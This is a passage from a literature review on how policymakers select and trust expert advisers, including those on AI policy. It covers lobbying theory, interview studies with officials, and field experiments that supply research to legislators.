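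Hall and Deardorff largely anticipated this objection. They reply that help from any group can free a legislator's time for neglected constituents, and that public-interest groups provide help too. But they concede that business dominates lobbying, and that matching help shifts legislators' effort towards whoever can pay for it. In their view, representation can suffer even if no legislator does anything wrong. A fellowship funded by an outside body raises the same difficulty because it provides free labour.

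The argument extends to investigations. Hall and Miler argue that legislators often challenge government agencies, despite having little capacity and weak incentives to do so, because interest groups subsidise the work. If the inquiries that Democratic chairs have promised for 2027 go ahead, committees will need a lot of this help, and some of the offers will come from companies whose competitors are under investigation.

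### Communities of experts

Hall and Deardorff mostly take a legislator's goals as given. Peter Haas, a political scientist who studied environmental agreements, asked where goals come from when a problem is so new that governments don't know what they want. In a 1992 essay he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim.

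Officials facing an unfamiliar problem ask such a community to explain what is happening. Its members then take posts in ministries and agencies, where their way of describing the problem becomes routine. Haas's best-known case was the plan to clean up the Mediterranean. He found that governments, including Algeria's, which had been wary, supported pollution controls more strongly after marine scientists and their allies gained influence in government.

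An official who trusts a community of experts can also trust a member they have never met. The expert gains standing from her training and from colleagues who give the same account. She can lose that standing if the community splits in public, even if she did nothing wrong.

The main objection is that officials may choose experts who tell them what they want to hear, in which case the experts only lend support to a decision already made. Haas proposed checking whether the experts held their views first, and whether governments that brought them in changed course more than governments that did not. If both are true, the experts probably had some effect. This test is reasonable, but a government that brings in the experts may already be more willing to change.

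AI as a whole has no such community. Atkinson and Beall, the two experts who spoke at the AI meeting that Rep. Min's office described, disagreed about which danger mattered most. Smaller groups may qualify, particularly those whose members work on narrow technical questions and tend to know one another.

### Four roles for an expert

An expert also has some choice about how to present herself. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) Roger Pielke Jr., who studies science policy, distinguished four roles. The bill on AI audits can illustrate them:

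- A pure scientist publishes research on testing AI models and leaves others to use it.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as whether an auditor can read training records through a chat window.
- An issue advocate argues for the bill or against it.
- An honest broker sets out the alternatives, perhaps mandatory audits, voluntary tests, liability rules or no law at all, and explains what each would do.

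Pielke thought that the first two roles suit questions on which people share goals and science can settle the facts. He argued that when values conflict or the facts are very uncertain, an expert has to choose between advocacy and brokering. He warned mainly against what he called stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert pushes a policy while claiming only to report the science. An open advocate is less of a problem, because her audience knows the direction of her bias and can allow for it. Crawford and Sobel's model supports him here, since their legislator can learn something from an expert whose bias is known and moderate.

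Critics reply that an honest broker is impossible, because someone has to decide which alternatives to list, and an expert who leaves out "no law at all" has already taken a side. Pielke treated the roles as ideal types and thought a diverse committee could be a better broker than one person. Congress probably came closest with the old Office of Technology Assessment, whose board was split evenly between the parties. It is less clear that a lone adviser could be a broker, or that offices would want her to be one, since an ally's office may just want the best argument for its bill. Pielke's typology describes what experts can do and why it matters for democracy, but the evidence on which experts officials call again comes from interviews with those officials.

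### Second opinions and checks

The models by Crawford and Sobel, by Sobel, and by Morris all start with one expert whose knowledge the policymaker cannot inspect. Much of their pessimism goes away if she can inspect it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most earlier theory into two extremes, one where experts can say anything and one where they can withhold evidence but can't falsify it.

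The second extreme favours the policymaker. Suppose AI companies can publish a verified safety score from one to five, and every company wants to look as safe as possible. A company with a five will publish. The policymaker will then assume that a silent company scored four at most, so a company with a four will publish too. The same reasoning applies down the scale until only a company with the lowest score has nothing to gain by publishing. The policymaker can therefore treat silence as a sign of a low score. This works only if she knows that the company ran the test and everyone agrees on what "safer" means. Sobel notes that full disclosure can fail in more general settings.

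Checking the expert's evidence also changes Morris's result. In his model, the policymaker already finds out whether the advice was correct, and the honest expert still loses standing. But he shows that honesty becomes sustainable if the expert can later prove what her evidence was. This gives experts a reason to attach their test results and to mark which parts of a memo are judgement. They can't prove a tacit sense of the subject in this way, though that is what makes some experts worth consulting.

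A second expert can help even when both are biased. Suppose the legislator setting the testing budget asks two experts, each of whom wants the budget to be $5m too high, and funds the lower of their two figures. If one expert tells the truth, the other gains nothing by lying, because inflating her figure wouldn't change the budget and understating it would get her less than she wants. Sobel states in his survey that, for this to work in general, the experts' biases must be small compared with the range of actions the policymaker could take in response.

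This method works only if both experts know the right figure and haven't agreed on a false one. Two engineers from the same trade association could easily agree to inflate their figures. Members of the same epistemic community may agree sincerely because they learned from the same people, so a legislator who phones three of them gets something closer to one independent opinion than three.

Consulting more experts can even leave a policymaker less informed. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* examines experts for whom disclosing verifiable evidence is costly, as it would be for an engineer who needs a week to document a claim. Under some conditions, each expert discloses less when others disclose more, because she expects their evidence to correct the policymaker's beliefs without hers. When hiding or falsifying evidence is costly instead, adding experts does not leave the policymaker less informed.

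None of this helps a legislator who consults only her allies. Hall and Deardorff expect each side of a dispute to lobby the legislators already known to be on its side. A legislator who supports an AI bill could then speak to a dozen experts without hearing from anyone who opposes it.

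## What officials say they look for in an expert

A few researchers have asked policymakers how they choose experts and whom they avoid. Most of these studies are small and concern health policy, but they record policymakers' own reasons for their choices, which advice from successful advisers can't provide.

In the most detailed account, *Identifying Trustworthy Experts* (2012), Haynes, Derrick and colleagues interviewed 18 civil servants, four current or former ministers and premiers, and four ministerial advisers in the Australian states of New South Wales and Victoria. To find these interviewees, the team spoke to 36 public health researchers whom peers had named as most influential in a national survey. The team asked them to recall recent public health laws on which they had seen policymakers use research, and to name those policymakers.

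An official who never consults researchers therefore had almost no chance of entering the sample. Six of the 18 civil servants held a doctorate or were studying for one. The interviews show how officials who already use experts choose among them, but provide little evidence about how to win over an official who doesn't.

The interviewers asked the official how she had come to work with the researchers on a particular law, how she found experts day to day, and how she would find one in a field new to her. The first question was useful because it's harder to give an idealised answer about something that happened.

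### How experts come to an official's notice

More than four fifths of the Australian civil servants said they found new experts mainly through their networks. They first asked colleagues in their own department and officials in other governments. One civil servant compared the process to pyramid selling, because each researcher brought her own contacts. A third of the civil servants also looked for interesting people at conferences.

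Nobody described a formal procedure for choosing experts. One civil servant could fill a committee within a few days by looking through the members of earlier committees. Two branches of government put research contracts out to open tender, but their staff often encouraged researchers they already knew to apply.

A fifth of the civil servants thought this was a problem. One complained of constantly seeing the same people on committees, when they could hardly be the only experts in the field. Another said that each state had its favourites, and several noticed that they tended to use whoever worked nearby.

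Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert (2023) report the same habit in California, where they interviewed 24 people in and around the state legislature for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*. Only three were legislators, and most of the rest were aides or legislative researchers. One interviewee admitted going to the "usual suspects", who were labour researchers at the University of California. The interviewee had no way to find other parts of the university that might have been just as useful.

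An official who keeps calling the same expert may never have heard of her rivals, so the calls don't necessarily mean he chose her over them. This supports the anonymous policy worker's claim from 2023 that chances to advise come easily to people with strong networks. It is also harder to tell, as a result, how much an established adviser's own qualities contributed to her position.

Officials have good reason to rely on recommendations, because somebody they trust has already dealt with the expert without problems. But Haynes and colleagues warn that new experts found this way will tend to share the views of whoever recommended them.

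Politicians, who in Haynes and colleagues' study include ministerial advisers, relied on their staff and colleagues too. Unlike the civil servants, three quarters of them also used media profile to identify experts. One thought a high profile was worth more than ten pages of publications. An adviser had no idea how to find an expert if there wasn't an obvious one in the media.

Both methods favour people who are already well known. Politicians sought out some researchers solely for their reputation for shaping policy, which presumably gave those researchers more influence over it. Haynes and colleagues could not work out whether politicians had first heard of these experts through the press or through the department.

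Civil servants were more open than ministerial advisers to approaches from experts they did not know. Two ministerial advisers avoided unsolicited meetings altogether. One explained that if an unfamiliar academic phoned, the adviser would not know the caller's standing or whether to trust the advice.

Some experts try to bypass officials by going straight to the minister. One civil servant called this extremely frustrating. Once the minister agrees to a meeting, the department has to write a briefing on it, which means guessing what the expert wants or chasing her to find out. The briefing also covers whether she is credible, so the officials she has frustrated are the ones assessing her. The civil servant advised planning the meeting with the department beforehand.

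Haynes and colleagues conclude that working with civil servants is usually the most effective route. Civil servants made up 18 of the 26 interviewees and had an interest in experts working through them, so the conclusion may be slightly biased in their favor. However, they did not exaggerate their own power. Asked whether one well-connected researcher could sway a department, a civil servant said the researcher could not do so on a large policy, because too many other people could screen out her proposal.

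### What ministers and civil servants weigh

Civil servants and politicians wanted many of the same qualities in an expert, but they gave priority to different ones. The table shows how many people in each group raised certain points in the Australian interviews.

| Point raised | Civil servants (18) | Politicians (8) |
|---|---|---|
| They prefer experts who understand government | Two thirds | All |
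| They consider whether the public will see the expert as independent | 4 | 6 |
| They want the expert's motives to be sincere | A quarter | 6 |
| They value clear communication | Under half | Nearly two thirds |
| They dislike experts who come out "with guns blazing" | A third | Half |

With only eight politicians, one person changes a share by more than 12 percentage points. The interviews were also open-ended, so an official who didn't mention a quality may still have cared about it. The larger gaps are probably real, because they fit the differences between the two jobs.

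Politicians often need experts they can name in public. One wanted researchers so well regarded that people would recognise their names when the politician quoted them, and called this "reflected competence". Another felt confident about a researcher because he had a title and "lots of letters after his name". Professors from the oldest universities were especially useful for convincing the press.

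Civil servants more often needed someone to do work that no one outside the department would see. They judged researchers by their past studies and by whether they had delivered good work on time and at a fair price. One said the researchers who most influenced policy were not always the most celebrated professors. An agency official who has seen an AI engineer's work might therefore value her advice even if she has no doctorate, while a minister who needs a well-known expert for a press conference might not.

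The stage of the policy also affected which experts officials wanted. Over half the interviewees valued researchers with a broad command of their field, particularly early on, when politicians wanted ideas for bold reforms and civil servants were comparing options. Specialists were more useful once civil servants were designing a programme or settling details. Practitioners disagree about whether an adviser should specialise, and the Australian interviews suggest that it depends on how far the policy has progressed. Officials may not consult an expert on auditing AI models while they are deciding whether to regulate AI, but may call several times when they draft the audit clause.

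Officials also wanted practical help, and some doubted that most researchers could give it. One civil servant, feeling out of his depth, had asked a government-funded researcher how to evaluate a policy. He found the framework the researcher produced impossible to use, and still remembered the frustration.

Being pleasant helped, as did being available at very short notice. But nearly a quarter of the civil servants had worked with researchers they considered poor collaborators and would do so again if they expected a good result. The policy worker's advice to be pleasant therefore seems sound but not essential, at least for an expert whose work is hard to replace.

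Every interviewee insisted that experts report research faithfully. One minister joked that if anyone was going to twist the evidence, it would be the minister. Politicians were especially wary of researchers who exaggerated the importance of their subject to get funding, and a minister said "you don't go back to those people twice".

Few of the civil servants worried about experts' motives. One said it didn't matter whether an expert enjoyed the limelight if she was right and had the research to prove it. This may be because more civil servants than politicians could check the research themselves. The politicians were closer to the listener in the economic models, who cannot verify what she is told. Haynes and colleagues did not test this explanation.

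### Why officials avoid some experts

A third of the Australian interviewees described a relationship with a researcher that had soured. They blamed researchers who expected government to move faster than it could, became disillusioned and attacked it. Some of these researchers had also revealed what officials told them in private. After such experiences, many officials avoided researchers not already known to understand policymaking.

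The researchers involved might describe these events differently, but the accounts support the claim that officials keep consulting advisers who are discreet. They also show that one expert's leak can make officials unwilling to hear from other experts.

Most officials valued researchers who were good with the media, but some pointed out that the same skill made a critic more dangerous. They kept people out of private discussions if they thought them "difficult to control" or likely to attack the government at a press conference. Appearing on television can therefore get an expert a minister's attention but also get her excluded from these discussions.

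Before deciding on a policy, these officials sometimes consulted opponents, occasionally just to show that they had listened to a range of views. Afterward, they seldom worked with anyone who was not "on our side". They expected an expert to keep supporting the policy despite compromises, or at least not to oppose it in public.

Policymakers also wanted the expert to be independent. She can meet both demands only if she disagrees early and in private. Haynes and colleagues worry that researchers will mute their criticism to keep their access. When interviewers asked whether researchers had a role in holding governments to account, none of the policymakers responded positively, although they accepted that researchers had a democratic right to criticise.

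Officials were reluctant to consult experts who did not understand government, even discreet ones. One interviewee in a minister's office felt uncomfortable asking for research because the people who supplied it did not know how the office worked. When the minister asked the interviewee to set up a group on a contentious social issue, the interviewee did not think to invite a researcher, even though plenty of research on the issue existed.

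Policymakers outside Australia make this complaint too. *Enablers and barriers for policymaker engagement in health research*, a 2025 review of what policymakers in many studies said about working with researchers, reports it as the most common criticism of researchers as individuals. One policymaker described researchers who wanted about 30 years of health records and did not realise that somebody would have to pay for the work. Such complaints lend some support to the policy worker's claim that advisers usually start in a relevant job, since a job near government is the obvious place to learn how it works.

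### Distrust and the people who overcome it

The Australians had mostly worked with researchers already, while American state legislators were more suspicious of them. In *Mutual Distrust*, Gollust, Seymour and colleagues (2017) report interviews with 215 health researchers at their annual conference in 2013 and with 43 state legislators and legislative staff (40 in the abstract) at theirs. Two thirds of the researchers invited agreed to take part. The interviewers stopped policymakers on their way to conference sessions, so we don't know who declined.

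More than half the policymakers said research was valuable to their work, but 34 of the 43 raised doubts about its credibility. Many suspected that whoever paid for a study had influenced the result. One wondered whether scientists who linked tanning beds to skin cancer had something against tanning beds. Another said that "both sides have statistics". Two mentioned a liberal bias in universities.

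The interviewers had asked for the biggest challenge to using research in health policy. That question was likely to draw complaints, but the policymakers brought up bias unprompted. Gollust and colleagues suspect that the distrust arises because legislators mostly hear about research in testimony, when lobbyists for each side present the studies that suit them.

Researchers were just as suspicious of legislators. Many thought that money and ideology decided policy, and few shared the policymakers' view that research needed careful scrutiny. Researchers who don't share that view will find it hard to reassure a legislator about bias, because they don't see why the legislator is asking. Legislators also disliked being lectured. One wanted to tell academics who arrived ready to teach that "this is not a teachable moment".

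Even suspicious policymakers trusted particular people. Many considered their own staff, committees and legislative research offices the most reliable sources. After those, they preferred local researchers they could meet. One elected official recalled their own doctor testifying on a bill. Another policymaker would not read a stranger's work, but would trust professionals at a nearby university after following their work for some time. The same policymaker added, "I agree with the thinking". It is hard to know how much of that trust came from the experts' record and how much from the policymaker's agreement with them.

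In *Translating evidence into policy*, an interviewee in Nepal said that officials there prefer the World Health Organization's estimates of how much illness different diseases cause to those of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. According to the interviewee, both organisations use the same method, but the World Health Organization has worked as the government's partner. If that is right, officials prefer its figures because of the relationship, not the quality of the method.

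Credentials and relationships can also reinforce each other. In a Nigerian study, *The challenge of bridging the gap between researchers and policy makers*, one official in Enugu State trusted a health research group because of its long and friendly relationship with the government. Another appreciated that the group published in prestigious international journals.

*Comparison of Research Framing Preferences and Information Use* (Morshed, Dodson and colleagues, 2017), a larger survey, compared 265 state legislators who gave priority to cancer or its causes with 77 advocates working on the same issues. Both groups rated, from one to five, how much various features of research information mattered. Legislators rated receiving it from someone they knew or respected at 4.20, while advocates rated this at 3.87. Advocates cared more than legislators did about whether the information was unbiased.

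Legislators rated unbiased information (4.36) and clear writing (4.50) higher than a familiar messenger. Most of the gap between legislators and advocates on the familiar messenger came from advocates under 50, who rated it 3.58, compared with 4.40 among legislators of the same age. Older legislators and older advocates hardly differed.

Legislators gave only 3.58 to research that supported a position they already held, one of their lowest ratings, though this is also the answer a legislator would want to give a university interviewer. When asked how often they contacted scientific experts for advice, they averaged 2.91, a little below the middle of the scale. Legislators can therefore care a great deal about who delivers research and still seldom ask experts for advice.

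### Trusting an office instead of a person

The Californian interviewees singled out two bodies whose research they could trust without knowing the researcher. The California Research Bureau, part of the state library, answers research requests from legislative staff. The California Health Benefits Review Program, which works with universities, summarises the evidence on every bill that would require health insurers to cover something.

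According to Ashtari and colleagues, legislators of both parties trusted these bodies because of how they operate. Neither the legislature nor the governor controls their funding. No party appoints their staff, and staff may not reveal their political beliefs at work. The bodies publish their methods, have other experts review their work, and have rules on conflicts of interest. They make no recommendations. One interviewee said lawmakers might dislike a finding, but accepted the source and went on to argue about the policy.

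One interviewee said that "just saying you're non-partisan doesn't make you non-partisan." The state Senate has its own research office, but its staff answer to the Senate's political leaders, and the interviewee said colleagues assumed its work would lean left.

Legislators often assumed that expert witnesses were biased too, because committee chairs choose who testifies at informational hearings. One interviewee recalled that when the minority offered speakers with a competing view, the Democratic majority cancelled the hearing. Republicans wanted objective criteria for selecting witnesses, while Democrats feared that such criteria would give "pseudo-scientists" a platform. An expert who accepts an invitation from one party's chair may lose some credibility with the other before testifying.

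A lone adviser can copy some of the two trusted bodies' practices, such as declaring her interests and showing how she reached her conclusions, but she can't easily match their secure funding or their reviewers. The two bodies refuse to make recommendations, which conflicts with the practitioners' advice to suggest wording for a bill. That advice makes sense for an expert helping one office, but a body that serves every office would lose its neutrality by following it.

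The interviewees preferred creating more bodies like these to training individual scientists or legislators. They pointed out that staff come and go quickly and that an individual can cherry-pick evidence. But they valued the scientists a fellowship programme had placed in legislative offices, because almost nobody on the committee staff could read a research paper comfortably.

The lobbyists' great advantage was that they answered questions faster than academics did. Committees sometimes heard 25 to 30 bills in one sitting, and an aide with a deadline may use an answer she trusts less because no other has arrived.

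### Legislators and AI

Health officials can judge experts by their licences, recognised specialisms and publications in journals with long-standing reputations. AI officials have few such credentials to go by when assessing somebody who tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and some of the people who know most have never been academics. A politician looking for a famous name may rely even more on the media than the Australians did, or on the name of the expert's employer, which is often a company with a stake in the advice.

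*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test, a survey emailed to 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021. The 129 offices that responded, about 2 per cent, came from 44 states, but not from California or Texas. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. The respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, since they chose to answer an unsolicited survey about it, and they answered before ChatGPT existed.

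The survey asked officials to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to each on AI policy. "Academic researchers and think tanks" were a single group. On AI in general, Democrats ranked this group second on average and Republicans ranked it third. Both parties ranked it second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competition.

The parties disagreed far more about private companies, which Republicans ranked one standard deviation higher than Democrats did, a large gap for a survey of this kind. Democrats were more willing to listen to international bodies. An engineer from an AI company might therefore find Republican offices more welcoming, while a university researcher could expect a fair hearing from either party if she kept to a specific question. Because the survey grouped academics with think tanks, it doesn't show whether legislators distinguish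 a professor from an analyst at a party-aligned institute.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied the hearings on several early state laws. In 2021 Colorado passed a law on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Insurers and business groups testified against it or asked for major changes, while consumer and civil rights groups supported it. No academics appeared, and the vote followed party lines. A year later six academics supported a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and it passed with some Republican votes.

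The academics may have helped, as Jacobson and colleagues suggest, but the two bills differed in too many other ways to tell. The second bill faced much weaker opposition, with only two witnesses against it. It dealt with police and schools instead of private insurers, and the people who used the technology disagreed among themselves.

### Party and trust in scientists

*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) finds a wider party gap in a much larger survey of about 3,500 people who work in or around American government, including congressional staff, civil servants, lobbyists, political journalists and judges. In that survey, 96.0 per cent of Democrats completely or partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7 per cent of Republicans.

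Most Republicans in these jobs trust scientists to some degree, and they trust them more than Republican voters do. The gap between the parties is widest at the top of the scale, where 44.1 per cent of Democrats and 9.9 per cent of Republicans trusted scientists completely. A trusted adviser needs something like complete trust, but the question was about scientists as a group. A Republican aide may distrust scientists in general and still rely heavily on one she knows, much as the suspicious state legislators did. The article gives no separate figures for congressional staff.

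The partisan gap in trust persisted even for prestigious institutions. Among Democrats, 61.2 per cent considered the National Academies, the country's best-known source of formal scientific advice, "very trustworthy", compared with 22.8 per cent of Republicans. An adviser who introduces herself as a member of a National Academies panel will impress some offices much more than others.

The evidence on think tanks is thinner. The Public Affairs Council, whose members include corporate lobbyists, surveyed 173 congressional and federal employees for its report *Surround Sound*. According to Associations Now's *Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game* (2019), 79 per cent trusted political information from think tanks and 61 per cent from lobbyists. Government sources were the most trusted, with the Government Accountability Office at 90 per cent and the Congressional Research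 Service at 88 per cent. These figures don't separate congressional staff from agency staff, or the many openly partisan think tanks from the rest.

### What officials say and what they do

In interviews published in Issues in Science and Technology, congressional aides told Sheril Kirshenbaum that they turned to lobbyists before think tanks. This may not contradict the numbers above, since different people answered different questions. An aide can trust a think tank more and still call a lobbyist first, because the lobbyist answers within the hour and knows how other offices plan to vote. If aides do this, surveys of trust are a poor guide to whom officials consult.

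In an early example of AI policy, Idaho passed a law in 2019 requiring public access to the workings of software that predicts whether a defendant can safely go free before trial. Jacobson and colleagues found that the head of the American Bail Coalition played a central part in drafting and amending the bill. The coalition represents companies that insure bail and lose business when courts release defendants without it, so he had an obvious financial interest. But he also had the time to help and a ready argument. He told legislators to leave the problem of racial bias to academics, and argued that they should at least make the software transparent. The legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

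In practice, how often congressional committees cite science also varies with the party in control. Furnas and colleagues examined the scientific papers cited in committee documents since 1995. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times more likely to cite science than those from Republican-controlled committees. When a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, its documents contained an average of 196 more scientific citations over the next two-year Congress. If the pattern holds, the change of majority in January 2027 will increase demand for people who can supply research.

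The parties also cited different research. Of the papers that committees cited at least twice, 31.1 per cent were cited by both parties, compared with the 58.7 per cent expected if party made no difference. Differing agendas explain only part of this. Furnas and colleagues paired documents with nearly identical titles and still found little overlap. In one pair, two documents on the minimum wage from think tanks on opposite sides cited 62 papers between them and had one in common.

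Officials in every interview study said they wanted unbiased evidence. The citations suggest that they, or the witnesses they invite, often look for evidence that supports their case. But citations show only what someone chose to put in a public document. An aide may have read the other side's studies, or phoned an expert who explained them, without recording it.

Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool* summarises a study that surveyed 68 scientists who held fellowships in congressional offices. They listed the main issues they had worked on and whether the office already had a position on each. The researchers separated science that defended an existing position from science that helped the office form one. Judging by the summary's title, defending existing positions was a large part of the work. An expert who hopes to change an office's position may find that the aide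 only wants evidence to support it.

The officials' answers still have some value. The Australians volunteered some unflattering facts, including that they shut out critics and took television appearances as proof of expertise, and people seldom invent such things to please an interviewer. Their more flattering claims, about wanting independent and fearless advice, need checking against behaviour. One way to do that is to offer legislators expertise and record who accepts.

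## Field experiments on bringing expertise to lawmakers

If an AI researcher briefs ten legislative offices for a year and those offices then cite more research in their bills than other offices do, the briefings may or may not have caused the difference. Offices that agree to see a researcher probably liked research already, and researchers tend to visit offices that welcome them. Interviews can't settle the question, because an official may not know what she would have done without the briefings.

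A field experiment tests whether a briefing has an effect by picking offices at random from a list to receive it, then comparing them with the rest. If the list is long enough, the two groups will be similar in party, staffing, curiosity, and qualities nobody thought to measure. If the groups later differ by more than chance could plausibly explain, the briefing is very probably the cause.

A field experiment only measures the effects of what the experimenter varied. If every office gets an email from the same think tank and only the text differs, the experiment can show the effect of the text, but not whether the offices would rather have heard from a professor.

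### Emails about AI policy

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, ran such an experiment on AI policy. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly all of them. Some offices received a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with fact sheets. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Each version came in two framings, one about economic and technological competition and one about ethics, for six emails in all. Every email also invited the office to a webinar for state legislators that December.

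Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control email, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. They concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, even on such a technical subject. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one, regardless of party, according to a blog post by Schiff and Schiff.

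Both percentages are relative to the control group. Neither the study's abstract nor the blog post gives the share of offices that engaged, so the absolute effect could be small. Another trial from the same year gives a rough idea of scale. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed state legislators a one-page brief on abuse and other harmful experiences in childhood. Recipients opened 18.7 per cent of the first emails and clicked the link in 3.2 per cent. If the control email on AI had the same click rate, 32 offices in every 1,000 would have clicked, compared with 41 for expert information and 43 for a story. The true numbers may be higher, since Schiff and Schiff also counted interest in the webinar.

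The links also differed. Emails to control offices linked only to a think tank's website, while emails to other offices linked to a fact sheet or to the story of a man police had arrested by mistake. An aide might find the story more interesting without trusting its sender any more. Because all the emails came from the same organisation, the experiment did not test whether an expert's credentials or reputation matter.

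Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Both results are correlations, since researchers cannot randomly assign these traits to states. The second may still matter to anyone repeating the experiment, because the emails went out about a year before ChatGPT appeared and before the surge in state AI bills. Legislative offices now know more about AI policy and hear from more people who want to discuss it.

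### Matching researchers with congressional offices

An email can make an office notice an expert. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme developed at Pennsylvania State University, tries to start a working relationship between them. Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tested it in 2019 on 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, all of whom worked on child and family policy. The programme has seven steps, which Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, set out:

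1. Programme staff ask a legislator's office about its policy goals and the evidence it needs.
2. They recruit researchers who know those subjects.
3. They match particular researchers with the office.
4. They train the researchers in how to communicate with legislators, and keep helping them afterwards.
5. They bring the researchers and the office together for a meeting.
6. The two sides agree on goals, tasks and dates.
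7. The researchers go on answering the office's requests, for example with research summaries or testimony.

The staff therefore do much of the work that practitioners advise experts to do themselves, such as finding out what an office needs before offering to help. Researchers are not allowed to lobby, and their training covers the lobbying rules.

Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned offices and, separately, researchers to treatment or control groups. Control offices received research-based material that was already public, and control researchers received a conventional training course.

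The main outcome was the wording of bills. In the six months after the programme began, the 96 offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation, of which 405 concerned children and families. Coders found language about research in 108 of those, such as references to studies, statistical results or calls for new research. The share of offices that introduced at least one of these 108 bills was 23.3 per cent higher in the programme group than in the control group.

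This figure counts offices, so it does not mean that the programme produced 23 per cent more bills. It is also unclear whether 23.3 per cent is a ratio or a gap in percentage points. The percentages in the article are consistent with a total of 92 offices, of which 60 introduced a bill with research language. If the two groups were equally large, the programme group had about six more of these offices than the control group if the figure is a ratio, or about 11 more if it is a gap in percentage points. In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Crowley and Scott describe the difference as statistically significant, but a handful of offices account for it.

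A bill could also qualify just by ordering a study, and some of the research language may have come from the researchers, because offices could ask them to supply text for a bill. An office that pastes in a researcher's paragraph has accepted free labour, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict, but nobody in the office necessarily thinks differently afterwards. The theory also predicts that free help will draw an office further into a subject. The trial found no sign of this, since both groups were equally likely to introduce a bill on children and families. But 92 per cent of the offices introduced one, which left little room for an increase.

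Crowley and colleagues also surveyed the aides, on average about six months after a first survey. Aides in the programme group valued research for understanding an issue 7 per cent more than aides in the control group. The groups did not differ in how much they valued research for deciding policy directly or for defending a position. The aides knew that researchers had been helping them, so a few may have answered out of politeness. Bills are better evidence in this respect, because an office has no reason to change a bill to please an experimenter.

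All the offices had agreed to a meeting before the trial compared them, so the results apply to offices at least willing to talk. The same people designed, ran and evaluated the programme. Others can check the coding because the bills are public, but a successful trial by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

During the trial, researchers in the control group reported knowing less about lobbying rules than before, saw less value for their own research in working with policymakers, and had less contact with them. Researchers in the programme gained on the first two measures, and their contact with policymakers did not fall significantly. The programme therefore seems to have prevented a decline in contact, an effect that would not have been visible without a control group. Crowley and colleagues link the decline to the politics of the time, when many researchers felt that science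 was under attack.

### The Texas programme

Hoelscher and colleagues adapted the matching programme for the Texas legislature, which meets for 140 days every two years and typically handles 7,000 or more bills. This schedule left little time for meetings or joint planning. They emailed 68 offices that had an interest in public health or a seat on a relevant committee, up to four times each, and enrolled 21. They matched 45 researchers with those offices, partly by expertise and partly by whether the researcher worked near the legislator's district.

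Fewer than a third of these promising offices accepted free help from experts. The Texas team had no control group, so its work does not replicate the congressional trial. In the team's first survey, legislators or their aides said that health data were important but that they did not actively involve researchers in legislation.

In *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators*, Menendez, Roebuck and colleagues (2025) evaluated the training that the Texas researchers received. They asked 59 researchers to rate themselves before and after the training.

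| What researchers rated | Possible scores | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in handling meetings with legislators | 10 to 40 | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| Knowledge of how policymakers work | 7 to 35 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Need for more training | 9 to 45 | 33.3 | 28.4 |

All three changes were statistically significant, but the study compared participants before and after the training, with no control group. People who have just finished a course usually report knowing more about the subject. The participants had also volunteered, and 85 per cent had communicated with a legislator's office at least once in the previous two years. Menendez and colleagues conclude that the training prepared researchers to deal with legislators, but their surveys show only that the researchers felt better prepared, since no legislator rated them.

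Without a control group, it is unclear whether the result overstates or understates the effect of the training. Knowledge in the congressional control group fell over time, and if the knowledge of untrained Texan researchers would have fallen too, the training helped more than the table shows.

Thirteen researchers attended a six-hour training session in person in February 2020, and 46 watched about two hours of recordings, which the team offered because of the pandemic. Overall gains were similar in the two groups, but the team did not randomly assign researchers to a format, and 13 people are too few to establish that the two formats work equally well.

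### Fact sheets and subject lines

Matching takes a lot of staff time because staff must interview each office and arrange each meeting, so the Penn State group also tested a less labor-intensive method, email. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive emails from researchers during the Covid-19 pandemic and 1,016 to receive none. They kept the control group small because it seemed unethical to withhold information from more legislators than the statistical analysis required.

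Over 13 months, each legislator in the larger group received up to 75 emails, or one or two a week. Each email went out under a researcher's own name, linked to a one- or two-page fact sheet, and included an offer to answer questions. The team chose subjects that legislative staff had been asking about, such as the pandemic's effects on drug overdoses and domestic violence.

Scott and colleagues then searched the legislators' social media posts about Covid-19 for some 200 phrases associated with research, such as "data shows". Legislators who had received the emails published 24 per cent more posts containing such phrases, with a margin of error from 4 to 48 per cent. They averaged 1.59 of these posts over 16 months, compared with 1.36 in the control group, so up to 75 emails produced about a quarter of an extra post per legislator. About 70 per cent of the legislators published no such posts.

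One kind of research language, about the need to create and share new knowledge, became less common in the emailed legislators' posts. The abstract gives the drop as 31 per cent, but the ratio of 0.31 in the results means a drop of 69 per cent. Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators with a steady supply of research may have felt less need for more of it. The researchers did not check whether the posts were accurate, so a legislator who misread a fact sheet in a post scored as highly as one who understood it.

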